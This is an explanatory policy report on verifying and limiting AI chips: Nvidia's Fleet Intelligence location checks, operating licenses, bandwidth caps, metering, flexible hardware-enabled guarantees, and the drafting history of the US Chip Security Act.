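In December 2025, Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence, software that lets data centers monitor their GPUs. An Nvidia official said the software could estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Installation was optional at the time.

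Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would work against smuggling, Infobae reports. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet the bill's requirements. Nvidia did not confirm this.

Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program that runs on the customer's server, reads data from the GPUs and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The program works on Hopper chips such as the H100 and on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but it includes attestation only for the newer two. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), which follows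 an article in The Register, says instead that the hardware signs the data on all of Nvidia's data-center GPUs. If TecnoAndroid is right, an H100 could send data through the software without proof of which chip the data came from.

According to CafeF, the signed data include network delay, power use and temperature. If the landmark measures the delay, the chip's owner cannot make the round trip look shorter than it was. But if a program on the owner's server measures it, the owner may have tampered with the measurement before the chip signed it, and the signature shows only that nobody changed the number afterward.

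On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but has not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply. It also has not given a start date or explained how it will verify locations during audits.

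Customers have one reason to accept monitoring. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, also from November, covers a report that cloud providers must join Nvidia's monitoring program to become official partners. That would matter to a data center that plans to buy more chips, but not to a shell company set up for one purchase.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is a much larger trial than any of the academic ones, but small compared with the millions of AI chips now produced each year. The figure also does not show how accurately the software locates GPUs or whether it has ever detected a diverted one.

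### A correctly located chip with a forbidden user

If the data center near Kuala Lumpur keeps its H100s and rents them to the company in Shanghai, the chips pass every check. The landmark times only its own messages to the chip, so the result is the same whether the customer is in Shanghai or Malaysia.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* uses a similar case to argue that location data reveal little about national security. A GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company's regional customers, or it might be in a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good objection to treating location as proof of lawful use, but not to using it against smuggling, where the violation is that the chip is somewhere it isn't allowed to be. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* explicitly leaves rented chips to other kinds of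 enforcement.

Better location checks might even make renting more attractive. If smuggled chips become easier to detect, a Chinese developer has more reason to leave the chips in Malaysia and use them over the network. The data center's customer records could reveal the arrangement if the contract is in the real customer's name.

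## Limiting or metering what a chip does

To keep the company in Shanghai from training models on rented H100s in Malaysia, a government would have to restrict or record what the chips do. BIS had asked for technical ideas to support its chip controls, and in January 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND described two, an operating license and chips that communicate quickly only within a fixed group. The paper's subtitle, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, refers to exempting chips that would otherwise fall under the 3A090 and 4A090 controls, which shows that the aim was partly commercial.

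### How an operating license works

RAND called its operating license "offline licensing", since the chip itself needs no network connection. Petrie worked out the firmware version in detail:

1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's ID. The ID has to be very hard to change, or one license would serve thousands of chips.
2. If the regulator approves, it signs a small file with its private key. The file contains the chip's ID, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work.
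3. When the chip starts, secure boot confirms that the firmware is genuine. The firmware then checks that the ID matches, that the license number is higher than any the chip has used before, and that the signature fits the regulator's public key.
4. The chip permanently records the license number, so that nobody can use the license twice, and adds the allowance to a counter.
5. The counter falls as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another license. If there is none, it reports an error and does no more computing.

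Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last about a week on an H100 running at roughly 1.7 billion cycles per second. He chose clock cycles over arithmetic operations because cycles track the time a chip is in use, every chip can count them, and his license only has to switch a chip on or off.

If the regulator stops renewing the license, the chip runs until it has used up its allowance and any licenses the owner has saved. To prevent stockpiling, Petrie suggested that regulators ask for attested proof that an owner has used its old licenses before issuing new ones. In RAND's version, an expired license would cut a GPU to 1 percent of its performance, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would then compute about as fast as 100 H100s at full performance.

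The permanent record in step 4 is a practical difficulty. Petrie wanted to keep it in tiny fuses that a chip can blow but never restore, and he guessed that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license used one fuse and a chip had 100, each license would have to last about 18 days for the chip to work for five years. Power cuts would make this worse, because the chip loses its remaining allowance when it switches off. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number each time it starts and send it to the regulator to be signed. This needs no record of old licenses, but every restart would depend on the regulator's reply.

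A license for a rented server covers whoever uses it, so the regulator would also have to check the data center's customers. Petrie thought chipmakers could deliver the licenses but should not decide who gets one, because refusing a customer would be bad for the chipmaker's public relations.

### Why a license is not a remote off switch

Under the remote throttling that Matheny proposed, a chip would run normally until someone sent it a signal to slow down or stop. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* rejects this approach because a smuggler can hide a chip, shield it from radio signals and keep it offline so that no signal reaches it. An operating license works like a dead man's switch on a train, which applies the brakes when the driver lets go. The chip stops unless someone renews its permission, so the regulator doesn't have to find it.

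Because a license stops a chip only when it expires, licensing works better against smuggling than in a sudden emergency. If a developer with week-long licenses started a dangerous training run, the regulator might have to wait up to a week for the chips to stop. Muehlhauser's power switch would be faster wherever the government could reach the building.

Shorter licenses would reduce the delay but require more signatures. In the *Embedded Off-Switches* design, each security block on a chip has its own counter, which starts at zero whenever the power comes on, and sends its own random number for the authorizer to sign. One of the paper's calculations assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licenses per block per day, which comes to 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Computers can produce signatures at that rate, but many data centers would rely on a single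 service that must never be down for long.

### Fixed sets and bandwidth caps

An operating license applies equally to a hospital's chatbot and a frontier training run. A fixed set is meant to separate them. The manufacturer groups chips into a pod and lets them exchange data at full speed only with one another. Traffic leaving the pod must use a much slower link. CNAS discussed one such proposal, which came out of a BIS request for comment and would limit traffic outside the pod to 1 gigabyte per second.

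Such a limit can cripple ordinary training because the chips have to pool their corrections after every batch. Take the model with 100 billion weights that 10,000 H100s could train in about 18 days, and suppose that the developer uses a million batches, at about 1.5 seconds each. Now divide the cluster into 40 pods of 250 chips:

- At 16 bits per weight, one set of corrections takes up 200 gigabytes.
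- If each pod's link carries 1 gigabyte per second in each direction, pooling takes at least 200 seconds.
- A million batches at more than 200 seconds each take over six years.

The same limit would barely affect a chatbot, as long as its model fits inside a single pod. If a pod produced 100,000 fragments of text per second at about five bytes each, it would send half a megabyte per second, or 1/2,000 of what the link allows.

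To be useful, a cap has to cover the pod as a whole. If each of the 250 chips could send 1 gigabyte per second outside the pod, they could share the transfer and finish it in less than a second, and the run would take about a month.

Developers can also pool corrections less often. The distributed run that produced INTELLECT-1 did so once every 38 minutes, and at that interval a 200-second exchange would add only about 9 percent to the training time. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether such methods can train models that match the best ones, which are far larger. But they are a good reason to doubt that a cap designed today would still work by the time most chips had it.

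Such limits would hurt some legitimate work more than they would hurt training by these newer methods. A large climate simulation, for example, may need many chips that exchange results constantly, and its programmers can't let the chips go half an hour without synchronizing. Ansari found no published analysis of which limit would stop frontier training while sparing scientific computing. Repairs are also a problem, because a pod would have to accept replacement chips while rejecting unauthorized ones. At the replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year that Avellar and Grunewald cited, a pod of 250 chips would need about one new chip a year.

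O'Gara and colleagues describe an adjustable cap as a more flexible alternative. Each chip checks the cryptographic identity of any chip it exchanges data with and connects to no more than a set number, which a regulator could later raise or lower. One way to enforce the cap would be to encrypt everything a chip sends to other chips and issue decryption keys only to the permitted group. This would also make it harder to steal model weights from the network. The H100 has circuits to encrypt data sent to the server's main processor, but the faster links between GPUs would probably need their own.

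An attacker may be able to defeat both designs by compromising only a few devices, whereas a smuggler who wants to use 10,000 chips locked by an operating license has to unlock nearly all of them. The compromised devices could join two capped clusters by carrying the averaged corrections from one to the other. Data could also leave through the server's main processor, though more slowly.

### Metering and the problem of adding up

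A meter counts a chip's operations without limiting its performance. O'Gara and colleagues call the combined record of these counts compute accounting. It could be used to check compliance with rules that apply above a certain amount of training computation, such as the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a 2023 US executive order, which the next administration revoked. Under that order, developers reported their own operation totals.

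Suppose a developer trains a model with exactly 10²⁶ operations on 10,000 H100s, at 40 percent of peak speed:

10²⁶ / (10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 25 million seconds, or about 290 days

Each chip contributes about 10²² operations, and a chip that spent the same months serving a chatbot could show a similar count. An inspector would have to combine nearly three million daily records from 10,000 chips, plus those of around 35 replacements, and establish that they all belong to one model to identify the training run.

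Adding up everything the chips did would overstate the computation used to train a model if some of them had also run experiments or served customers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore proposes attaching a signed receipt to each intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. The next chip adds its own contribution and passes the receipt on.

Adding receipts together can still count the same work more than once. After a month, the weights in the example have a receipt for about 10²⁵ operations, and all 10,000 chips start the next batch from those weights. If each chip's new receipt includes those 10²⁵ operations, adding the receipts counts the first month 10,000 times, for a total of about 10²⁹. The receipts have to identify the earlier work, so that the system counts it once and adds only what each chip has done since.

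If that problem were solved, the chips could combine the detailed receipts into a statement that a model took fewer than, say, 10²⁶ operations. An inspector would not need to see the data, the design or even the exact total.

It is harder to prove that a forbidden run did not happen. At full speed, 10,000 H100s can do about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, enough for three runs of the size in the example. To rule out even one, the owner has to account for more than two-thirds of the cluster's capacity, including time when the chips were idle. The inspector also has to know about all the owner's chips, which again requires a registry.

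A developer could also spread a run over several cloud companies. Ansari cites a RAND model in which a customer disguises the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, as 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. Meters would record every job correctly, but nobody would see the whole run unless the companies shared their records. A run can also benefit from computation that its meter doesn't count, for instance when a developer trains on text that another large model wrote. Petrie, Aarne and their co-authors consider this an open but probably solvable problem.

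Existing meters are weak. The H100 has performance counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and Ansari considered them the easiest kind of meter to manipulate. Software that analyzes power use and network traffic has recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it on the users who matter to a regulator, those who disguise their work.

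### Rules that can change after the sale

All of these limits have to be set in advance, and algorithmic progress keeps making them outdated. David "davidad" Dalrymple came up with the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a design for a chip whose rules can change after the sale. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without new hardware. Petrie, Aarne, Nora Ammann and Dalrymple developed the idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned.

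In one design, a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second chip called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can inspect it, encrypt it, sign statements about it or block it. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a circuit wipes the secret keys and can also blow fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. This circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

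The guarantee processor would be programmable, so it could meter operations, check location or require a license for some jobs and not others. It could also block the AI chip unless the owner regularly installed a signed update, for example every three months. An update could lower the threshold above which training runs need a license from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations once better algorithms had made smaller runs dangerous. That would solve part of the threshold problem, though a lower limit would also affect more developers.

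The design leaves open who may change the rules. It could be the chip's owner, a national regulator or a group of states that must jointly sign each update. An owner could also commit to a rule for a fixed period, with no way to remove it early, and let others verify the commitment.

The four researchers were thinking mainly of agreements between governments that don't trust each other. A state might accept a limit on training if it could confirm that its rivals were keeping to the same limit and didn't have to show them its models. Under a verification-only agreement, chips would produce evidence of compliance but wouldn't block anything. Under a stricter one, they would enforce shared rules that no state could change alone. A state that makes its own chips could still leave the agreement by producing chips without the guarantee processor.

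A simple game-theory model from the same project suggests when an agreement would hold. Cheating would have to give at most a 75 percent chance of winning the race for AI dominance, uncoordinated development would have to carry at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and winning could be worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as keeping the balance of power. These numbers fit a calculation in which losing and catastrophe both count as zero:

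0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1

The result roughly equals the value of staying in the agreement, which is set at 1. A government that saw only a 2 percent risk and valued victory at twice the status quo would get 0.98 × 0.75 × 2 ≈ 1.5 and have reason to cheat. The model is therefore weak evidence about whether a real agreement would last, since governments may disagree widely about both the risk and the value of victory.

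Dalrymple originally hoped that the chips could enforce the rules by themselves, without any authority knowing who owned them or where they were. The 2025 report considers this unlikely to be feasible, at least at first. A chip can't determine whether someone who searches a program for security flaws wants to repair them or exploit them, and nobody can yet define a "safe" model precisely enough for a chip to check. Early devices would also need occasional physical inspections, which would require a registry of owners and locations.

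The four researchers were confident that some variant of the design is feasible, but expected early versions to "compromise on security and the sophistication of supported rules". They suggested, as a first step, that a modified network card could act as the guarantee processor for a whole server, protected by locks, seals and cameras. This would suit a data center operator who wants to prove good conduct.

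### How much of this exists

By 2026 many of the technologies needed to limit or meter a chip's use existed, but mostly in products with other purposes. For example, Intel sells a service called Intel On Demand that unlocks features on processors a customer already has. RAND saw it as similar to offline licensing.

| Mechanism | What already exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Operating license | Secure boot and rollback protection on the H100; Intel On Demand | A license check that survives physical attack; confirmed space to record used licenses |
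| Fixed set | Fast links within groups of GPUs | An enforced limit on traffic outside the group |
| Metering | Performance counters on the H100 | Meters that resist manipulation; a proven way to combine them |
| FlexHEG | Open-source designs for security processors, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra | A suitable enclosure; methods for checking complex jobs |
| Joint approval by several states | Cryptography that requires several signatures | A prototype; rules for a state that does not respond |

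In April 2026 Ansari rated flexHEGs as needing research and development, and joint approval as speculative. He also noted that nobody had published an estimate of how much a guarantee processor would slow the AI chip by handling all its traffic. The slowdown could determine whether anyone buys the design, because a chip that is often idle while waiting for data is poorly suited to training.

Petrie and his co-authors thought that reaching a very high standard of physical security and developing the verification methods could take several years. Ansari repeated CNAS's estimate that hardware features would take four years after development to become widespread. Petrie's firmware license could be ready much sooner, but a government could not use it to learn what the chips were doing.

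### Failure, abuse and lost sales

A chip that stops working unless its license is renewed can shut down by mistake. If a storm cut a data center's connection on the day its licenses expired, every service running there could go down. *Embedded Off-Switches* proposes licenses that last for days, with satellite links or a courier carrying a storage device as a backup. This is sensible for short outages, but each extra day of validity also gives a smuggler another day of use.

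The regulator's private key is a more serious risk. If an attacker destroyed every copy, all the chips would eventually stop working permanently. A thief with a copy could issue unlimited licenses. The proposed precautions are keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign each license together. Separate keys for each batch matter most in the *Embedded Off-Switches* design, which builds the matching public key into the chip's circuits. After a theft, the regulator could not replace that key without replacing the chips. A firmware license is easier to repair, because an update can install a new key.

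The holder of the key might also abuse it. A US administration could refuse to renew an ally's licenses during a trade dispute, or a government could cut off a political opponent's company. Ansari considered this the main objection to remote disablement and expected chip-importing countries to resist it. Petrie and his co-authors acknowledged that a global system would have "significant potential for abuse" and suggested requiring several major states to approve the rules.

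Joint control works well against a state that wants to impose a rule on everyone else, but less well against one that wants to switch chips off, because regulators can block an operating license by withholding signatures. Suppose six of nine regulators have to sign each license, in line with Petrie's example of a two-thirds requirement. Any four could then shut down the chips by refusing to sign. If all nine had to sign, any one could do it. Lowering the requirement makes a shutdown harder but lets a smaller group of regulators license a dangerous user.

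A flexHEG that only verifies claims avoids this problem because it gives nobody the power to stop a chip. Its designers argued that it would give states no new coercive power. Governments could still compel owners to hand over the receipts, but these could reveal less than an ordinary inspection would.

Chipmakers may worry that customers will choose a competitor whose chips no foreign government can disable. Supporters usually reply that the features could open markets that export controls would otherwise close, as Petrie argued for his firmware license. CNAS (2024) proposed exempting chips with approved security features from new restrictions, and the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists operating licenses, fixed sets and metering among the features that could qualify.

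This reply is convincing for customers whom the US government would otherwise block from buying. A buyer who can already import H100s gains nothing from an operating license and takes on a new risk. O'Gara and colleagues also warned that governments might need extremely high confidence in the features before relaxing existing controls, so chipmakers could bear the cost years before any new market opened. They saw a smaller commercial benefit that would not depend on export policy, since Nvidia could use the features to enforce its own terms of sale, for instance against customers who build AI clusters from cheaper gaming cards.

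## From Commerce Department study to the Chip Security Act

In October 2023, when few of the features described above existed outside research papers, BIS asked the public how technology could help enforce its chip rules. It wanted ways to stop buyers from combining large numbers of controlled chips to train dangerous models. Three years later, Congress was close to passing the narrower Chip Security Act. The Act would require evidence that an exported chip had not gone to a restricted country, but would not restrict what the chip computes.

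### What the Commerce Department studied

RAND's paper on operating licenses and fixed sets came out three months after the request, but BIS did not turn either idea into a rule. On March 27, 2024, BIS leaders told reporters that they had no immediate plans to make companies monitor exported chips with location tracking or other hardware, according to Export Compliance Daily's *No Plans to Mandate Location, Tech Monitoring of Chip Exports*. "There's no technological silver bullet out there," said Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS. He wanted someone to show that a method worked before BIS tried to mandate it. At the Pentagon, he had spent a lot of time trying to track sensitive goods in shipping containers and found it harder than people think.

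Thea Kendler, another senior BIS official, said the agency strongly expected companies to check where their chips were going but was not requiring them to track the chips.

Estevez's caution was reasonable, since nobody had tried location checks on a large fleet of AI chips. But it also created a deadlock, because chipmakers had little reason to develop and test a feature that no rule required, and BIS would not require the feature until somebody had tested it.

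With $11 billion for research and development, the CHIPS offices could have broken the deadlock. *CHIPS Initiative*, a profile by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists the programs this money was meant for. The largest research budget it gives for fiscal year 2025 is just over $1 billion, for a national center that develops prototypes of new semiconductor technology. It also lists a program for chip packaging, up to three manufacturing institutes, and a $23 million program on measurement, standards and testing. Researchers in any of these could have worked on tamper-resistant cases or on tests of location checks. But the profile doesn't list a program for AI chip security features, and the Commerce Department's interest in them is easier to trace at BIS.

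### The AI Action Plan and the hidden trackers

The Trump administration was more open to the idea. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the government to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern, as Transformer reports. This wording did not commit anyone to a rule, but "existing" implied that some chips already had the features needed to check their location, which Estevez had not assumed.

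In August, Reuters reported that US authorities had been hiding location trackers in some shipments of AI chips. The report, which Nation Thailand reprinted as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, relied on unnamed sources, who said the tactic applied only to shipments under investigation. Investigators have used such trackers for decades, for instance on airplane parts, so this was probably not a result of the Action Plan. Trackers cover chips in transit, which timing checks miss, but the authorities have to suspect a shipment before it leaves.

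### The first version of the bill

Congress had started earlier, when Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on May 8, 2025. The bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before anyone exported it, reexported it or transferred it within a foreign country. It covered everything in 3A090 and 4A090 and some closely related entries, which would have included the fastest gaming cards.

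License holders would have had to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had diverted it to the wrong user or tampered with it. If the distributor in the earlier examples had learned that its Malaysian customer had resold a server full of H100s, it would have had to report the sale even if the buyer was another company in Malaysia.

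In a second stage, the bill would have required the Commerce Department to study further mechanisms with the Defense Department within a year. The study would have had to cover "workload verification methods", meaning ways to check what a chip is computing, and ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. If the Commerce Department found any mechanism appropriate, it would have had to require it within two more years. The text did not rule out operating licenses, meters or remote shutdown, so any of these could have become mandatory.

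Finally, the bill would have allowed, but not required, the department to keep a registry of each covered chip's location and current user, and to demand the necessary information from license holders.

### How the House rewrote it

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsored the House bill, with the Democrat Bill Foster as a co-sponsor. By July 15, 2025, a draft substitute, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), had weakened the Senate text considerably. It doubled the main deadline to a year and accepted on-site audits and company certifications as security mechanisms. It also removed workload verification and changes to a chip's function from the list of things to study.

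The draft also added a provision that nothing in the act would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch disables a chip remotely, and geofencing makes a chip work only inside a permitted area.

Huizenga prepared a version of this text as an amendment to that year's defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). This rough discussion draft gave the department two years to finish its study of further mechanisms but only one year to report the results. It also contained a bracketed question about what record the department was supposed to keep. The act did not become law that year.

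On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised substitute by 42 votes to 0, as Bill Huizenga's office announced in *UNANIMOUS*. Chairman Brian Mast argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country that exports advanced AI chips needs confidence that they won't end up with the Chinese military. On June 28, Huizenga submitted another version for the House's 2026 defense bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

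| | Senate bill, May 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 | Defense bill amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year, with a report to Congress after 210 days and a proposed rule after 270 |
| What the mechanism has to do | Verify the chip's location | Show reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same, as far as this is consistent with the department's own recommendations |
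| What companies report | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Any failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including signs of tampering | The same, but the department may leave this duty out |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years, then yearly for three years |
| Stronger mechanisms the department finds appropriate | It must require them within two years of the study | It may require them | It may require them |

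The March 2026 text would have required the Commerce Department to go as far as was practicable, but the June text would require it to go only as far as its own report recommended. If the department opposed location checks, it could recommend yearly audits and do nothing more.

If the June text became law in mid-December 2026, the report would be due in July 2027, the proposed rule in September and the final rule in December. The department would have about three months to collect comments on the proposal and revise it. It might not have to require stronger mechanisms, and if it chose to after the first study, it could wait until the end of 2030.

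In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, complained about the same delays in the March text. Rehman wanted the public to press the Commerce Department to move well ahead of the deadlines, since they are only upper limits. That is possible for the first requirement, because some of the tools already exist and a firmware update or an audit doesn't require a new chip.

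### What would count as a mechanism

The June amendment lists these mechanisms:

- Periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination.
- Periodic statements by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity the department considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for.
- "Ping-based" location verification, in which a trusted landmark server times the chip's replies.
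- Any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that the department finds can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

The act would therefore not necessarily require a tracker in every chip. An American cloud company that runs its own data center in Malaysia could comply with a signed statement if it could show continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. An independent Malaysian data center would need audits or timing checks unless the department decided it was reliable.

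The department could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. A chip in a Microsoft data center in Ireland is less likely to end up in Shanghai than one bought by a new company in Kuala Lumpur. But smugglers would look for the countries with the weakest requirements, so the department would have to update the requirements as smugglers moved.

Rehman objected that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, which gives a dishonest owner time to prepare. This is a serious weakness if audits are the only mechanism. The alleged replica servers in the Super Micro case illustrate how owners could prepare for an expected visit. The department's rule could fix this by requiring random audits at short notice. The department would then need a list to sample from, and the June text still makes the registry optional. That text did expand the department's power to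 gather information for a registry, though, allowing it to question anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or exporting a covered chip, not just license holders.

The act has several limits that keep costs down:

- It covers only products designed or marketed for data centers, and excludes central processors and network switch chips.
- It does not apply to chips in the United States.
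- It does not direct the department to require any location check that needs physical changes to hardware. Firmware checks would be acceptable, but they share the weaknesses described earlier, especially against an owner with physical access.

As worded, the requirement applies to chips that are exported, reexported or transferred. An H100 that reached Malaysia in 2025 would not need a mechanism until it moved again, and someone planning to move it illegally would be unlikely to install one. The requirement would therefore affect new chips first, and the large stock already abroad would be checked only if owners agreed or other rules required it. Buyers of new chips also have the most to lose from breaking the rules, because they will probably want to buy more.

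The 2026 texts also dropped the duty to report a diversion to the wrong user. Companies might instead have to report a failure to confirm that a chip has stayed out of a destination of concern, meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other country the department adds. If the company in Shanghai rented the H100s in Malaysia, there would be nothing to report, because the chips would be in a permitted place. Congress addressed renting in separate bills.

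### Backdoors and kill switches

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way into a device for someone other than its owner. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking in advanced chips, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors.

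A few days later David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a built-in kill switch would give hackers and hostile states a permanent flaw to exploit. His example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. Government agencies would have held the keys to it. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and the project failed. Reber accepted features such as remotely locating or wiping a lost phone, because they are optional software that the user controls.

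His argument is strong against remote shutdown because, as with the operating licenses in the previous section, whoever stole or controlled the key could stop a large number of chips at once. The argument is much weaker against a timing check, which only has the chip sign a random number. Someone who broke into the landmark could falsify results or learn roughly where chips are, but could not read a customer's data or switch anything off.

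By the time of the summons, the House draft already said that the act did not direct the department to require kill switches, which is weaker than forbidding it to do so. The June 2026 text likewise says that nothing in it directs the department to require one, but it also says that nothing in it limits the department's other enforcement powers. If existing export law allows BIS to demand a shutdown feature as a condition of a license, the act would not take that power away. The clause therefore gives foreign buyers who worry about kill switches some reassurance but no guarantee.

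Fleet Intelligence fitted Reber's distinction while it was optional, but Nvidia abandoned that distinction when it decided to require foreign cloud companies to use the software. The software still only monitors chips, but it runs on the customer's server, where a flaw in it could give an attacker a way in, so it adds more risk than a timing check alone. The June text requires the department to examine whether stronger mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities or slow the chips, and how much it would cost to defeat those mechanisms on a large scale. Scale matters because a smuggler supplying a big training run has to defeat the check on thousands of chips, while a laboratory demonstration has to defeat it on only one.

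### False alarms and the burden on honest owners

The 2026 texts would make false alarms more common. The 2025 Senate bill would have required companies to report credible information that something was wrong. The later texts would instead require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that all is well, which includes every case where a chip stops responding for an innocent reason.

At the replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year cited earlier, hardware failures alone would produce about 450 of these reports a year for a fleet of 100,000 chips, or more than one a day. Network faults would add more. The texts therefore allow companies "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism before they have to report. How well this works depends on what the department considers reasonable. If companies had only an hour, BIS would receive reports of every network outage, but three months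 would give a smuggler time to sell the chips and have them running in Shanghai before anyone told BIS.

The stronger wording does have an advantage, because a company that had to report only credible information could avoid learning anything. Under the newer wording, a chip's failure to respond would have to be explained. Timing checks need this rule because a smuggler can always unplug a chip.

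### Trust abroad

Foreign customers may object to a US-mandated check even if it cannot harm their chips. Tao Burga, a fellow at the Institute for Progress who supports location verification, responded to the privacy objection in AI Frontiers. He said a timing check reveals nothing about what a customer does with a chip and gives only its rough position, enough to tell whether the chip is still in the country to which it was exported.

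That is true of the timing check, but owners may have to accept closer monitoring. Fleet Intelligence reportedly also collects power use and temperature, which can show when a cluster is busy. On-site auditors would see even more. Under the June text, the department would work out how the rules could apply in countries whose privacy laws restrict what a data center may send abroad.

Supporters also argue that better checks would let the United States sell more chips. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Burga suggested that exporters could ship more to countries that are "maybe semi-trusted" while making sure nobody sent the chips on to adversaries. CNAS had argued in 2024 that because the Commerce Department cannot tell who holds a chip after export, its controls apply to everyone in a country, whatever the use.

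The bill does little to guarantee this benefit. The department would have to include any recommendations for more flexible export controls in its reports to Congress, but would not have to loosen the controls. The July 2025 draft went slightly further and mentioned faster license processing for chips with enhanced mechanisms. By June 2026 the text mentioned only "incentives". A chipmaker would have to pay for the mechanism within a year, with no assurance of when or whether it could sell more.

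China's questioning of Nvidia shows that even a proposal for tracking can reduce trust in a company. But it is weak evidence of how other customers would react, because China is the main country the checks are meant to keep chips out of, and its government has its own reasons to steer buyers toward Chinese chips. The reactions of data centers in Malaysia or the Gulf states would be more informative.

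### Feasibility and cost

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia had presented Fleet Intelligence by then, and the objection is hard to reconcile with the private assurances that Foster described.

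Calling these systems "infeasible" became hard to defend once Nvidia announced its own requirement for foreign cloud companies. The timing also matters legally, because the first rule may only use techniques that are feasible on the day the act becomes law, and Fleet Intelligence was available before then. The systems can still fairly be called "untested", since no published test measures how often they miss a diverted chip or wrongly flag an honest owner.

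The cost to the government looks small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated spending of $12 million between 2026 and 2031, which Congress would have to provide separately. That would pay for studies and rule-writing but not for many foreign inspections, so the bill depends on companies to do most of the checking. Their costs vary with the mechanism. The higher estimates for a network of landmarks came to $12.5 million a year, while regular audits of many small data centers could cost far more. Reuters expected the bill to bring new compliance costs for Nvidia but thought the company's announcement might ease some of the lawmakers' concerns (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*).

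Under the June text, the department could waive the requirements if the mechanisms did serious commercial damage. It would have to find that the requirements were an undue burden on US competitiveness and inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had failed to deal with a large supply of foreign chips outside the rules. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. The department would struggle to justify a waiver soon, because Huawei's chip output in 2026 is expected to be only 1 or 2 percent of US output, measured by performance.

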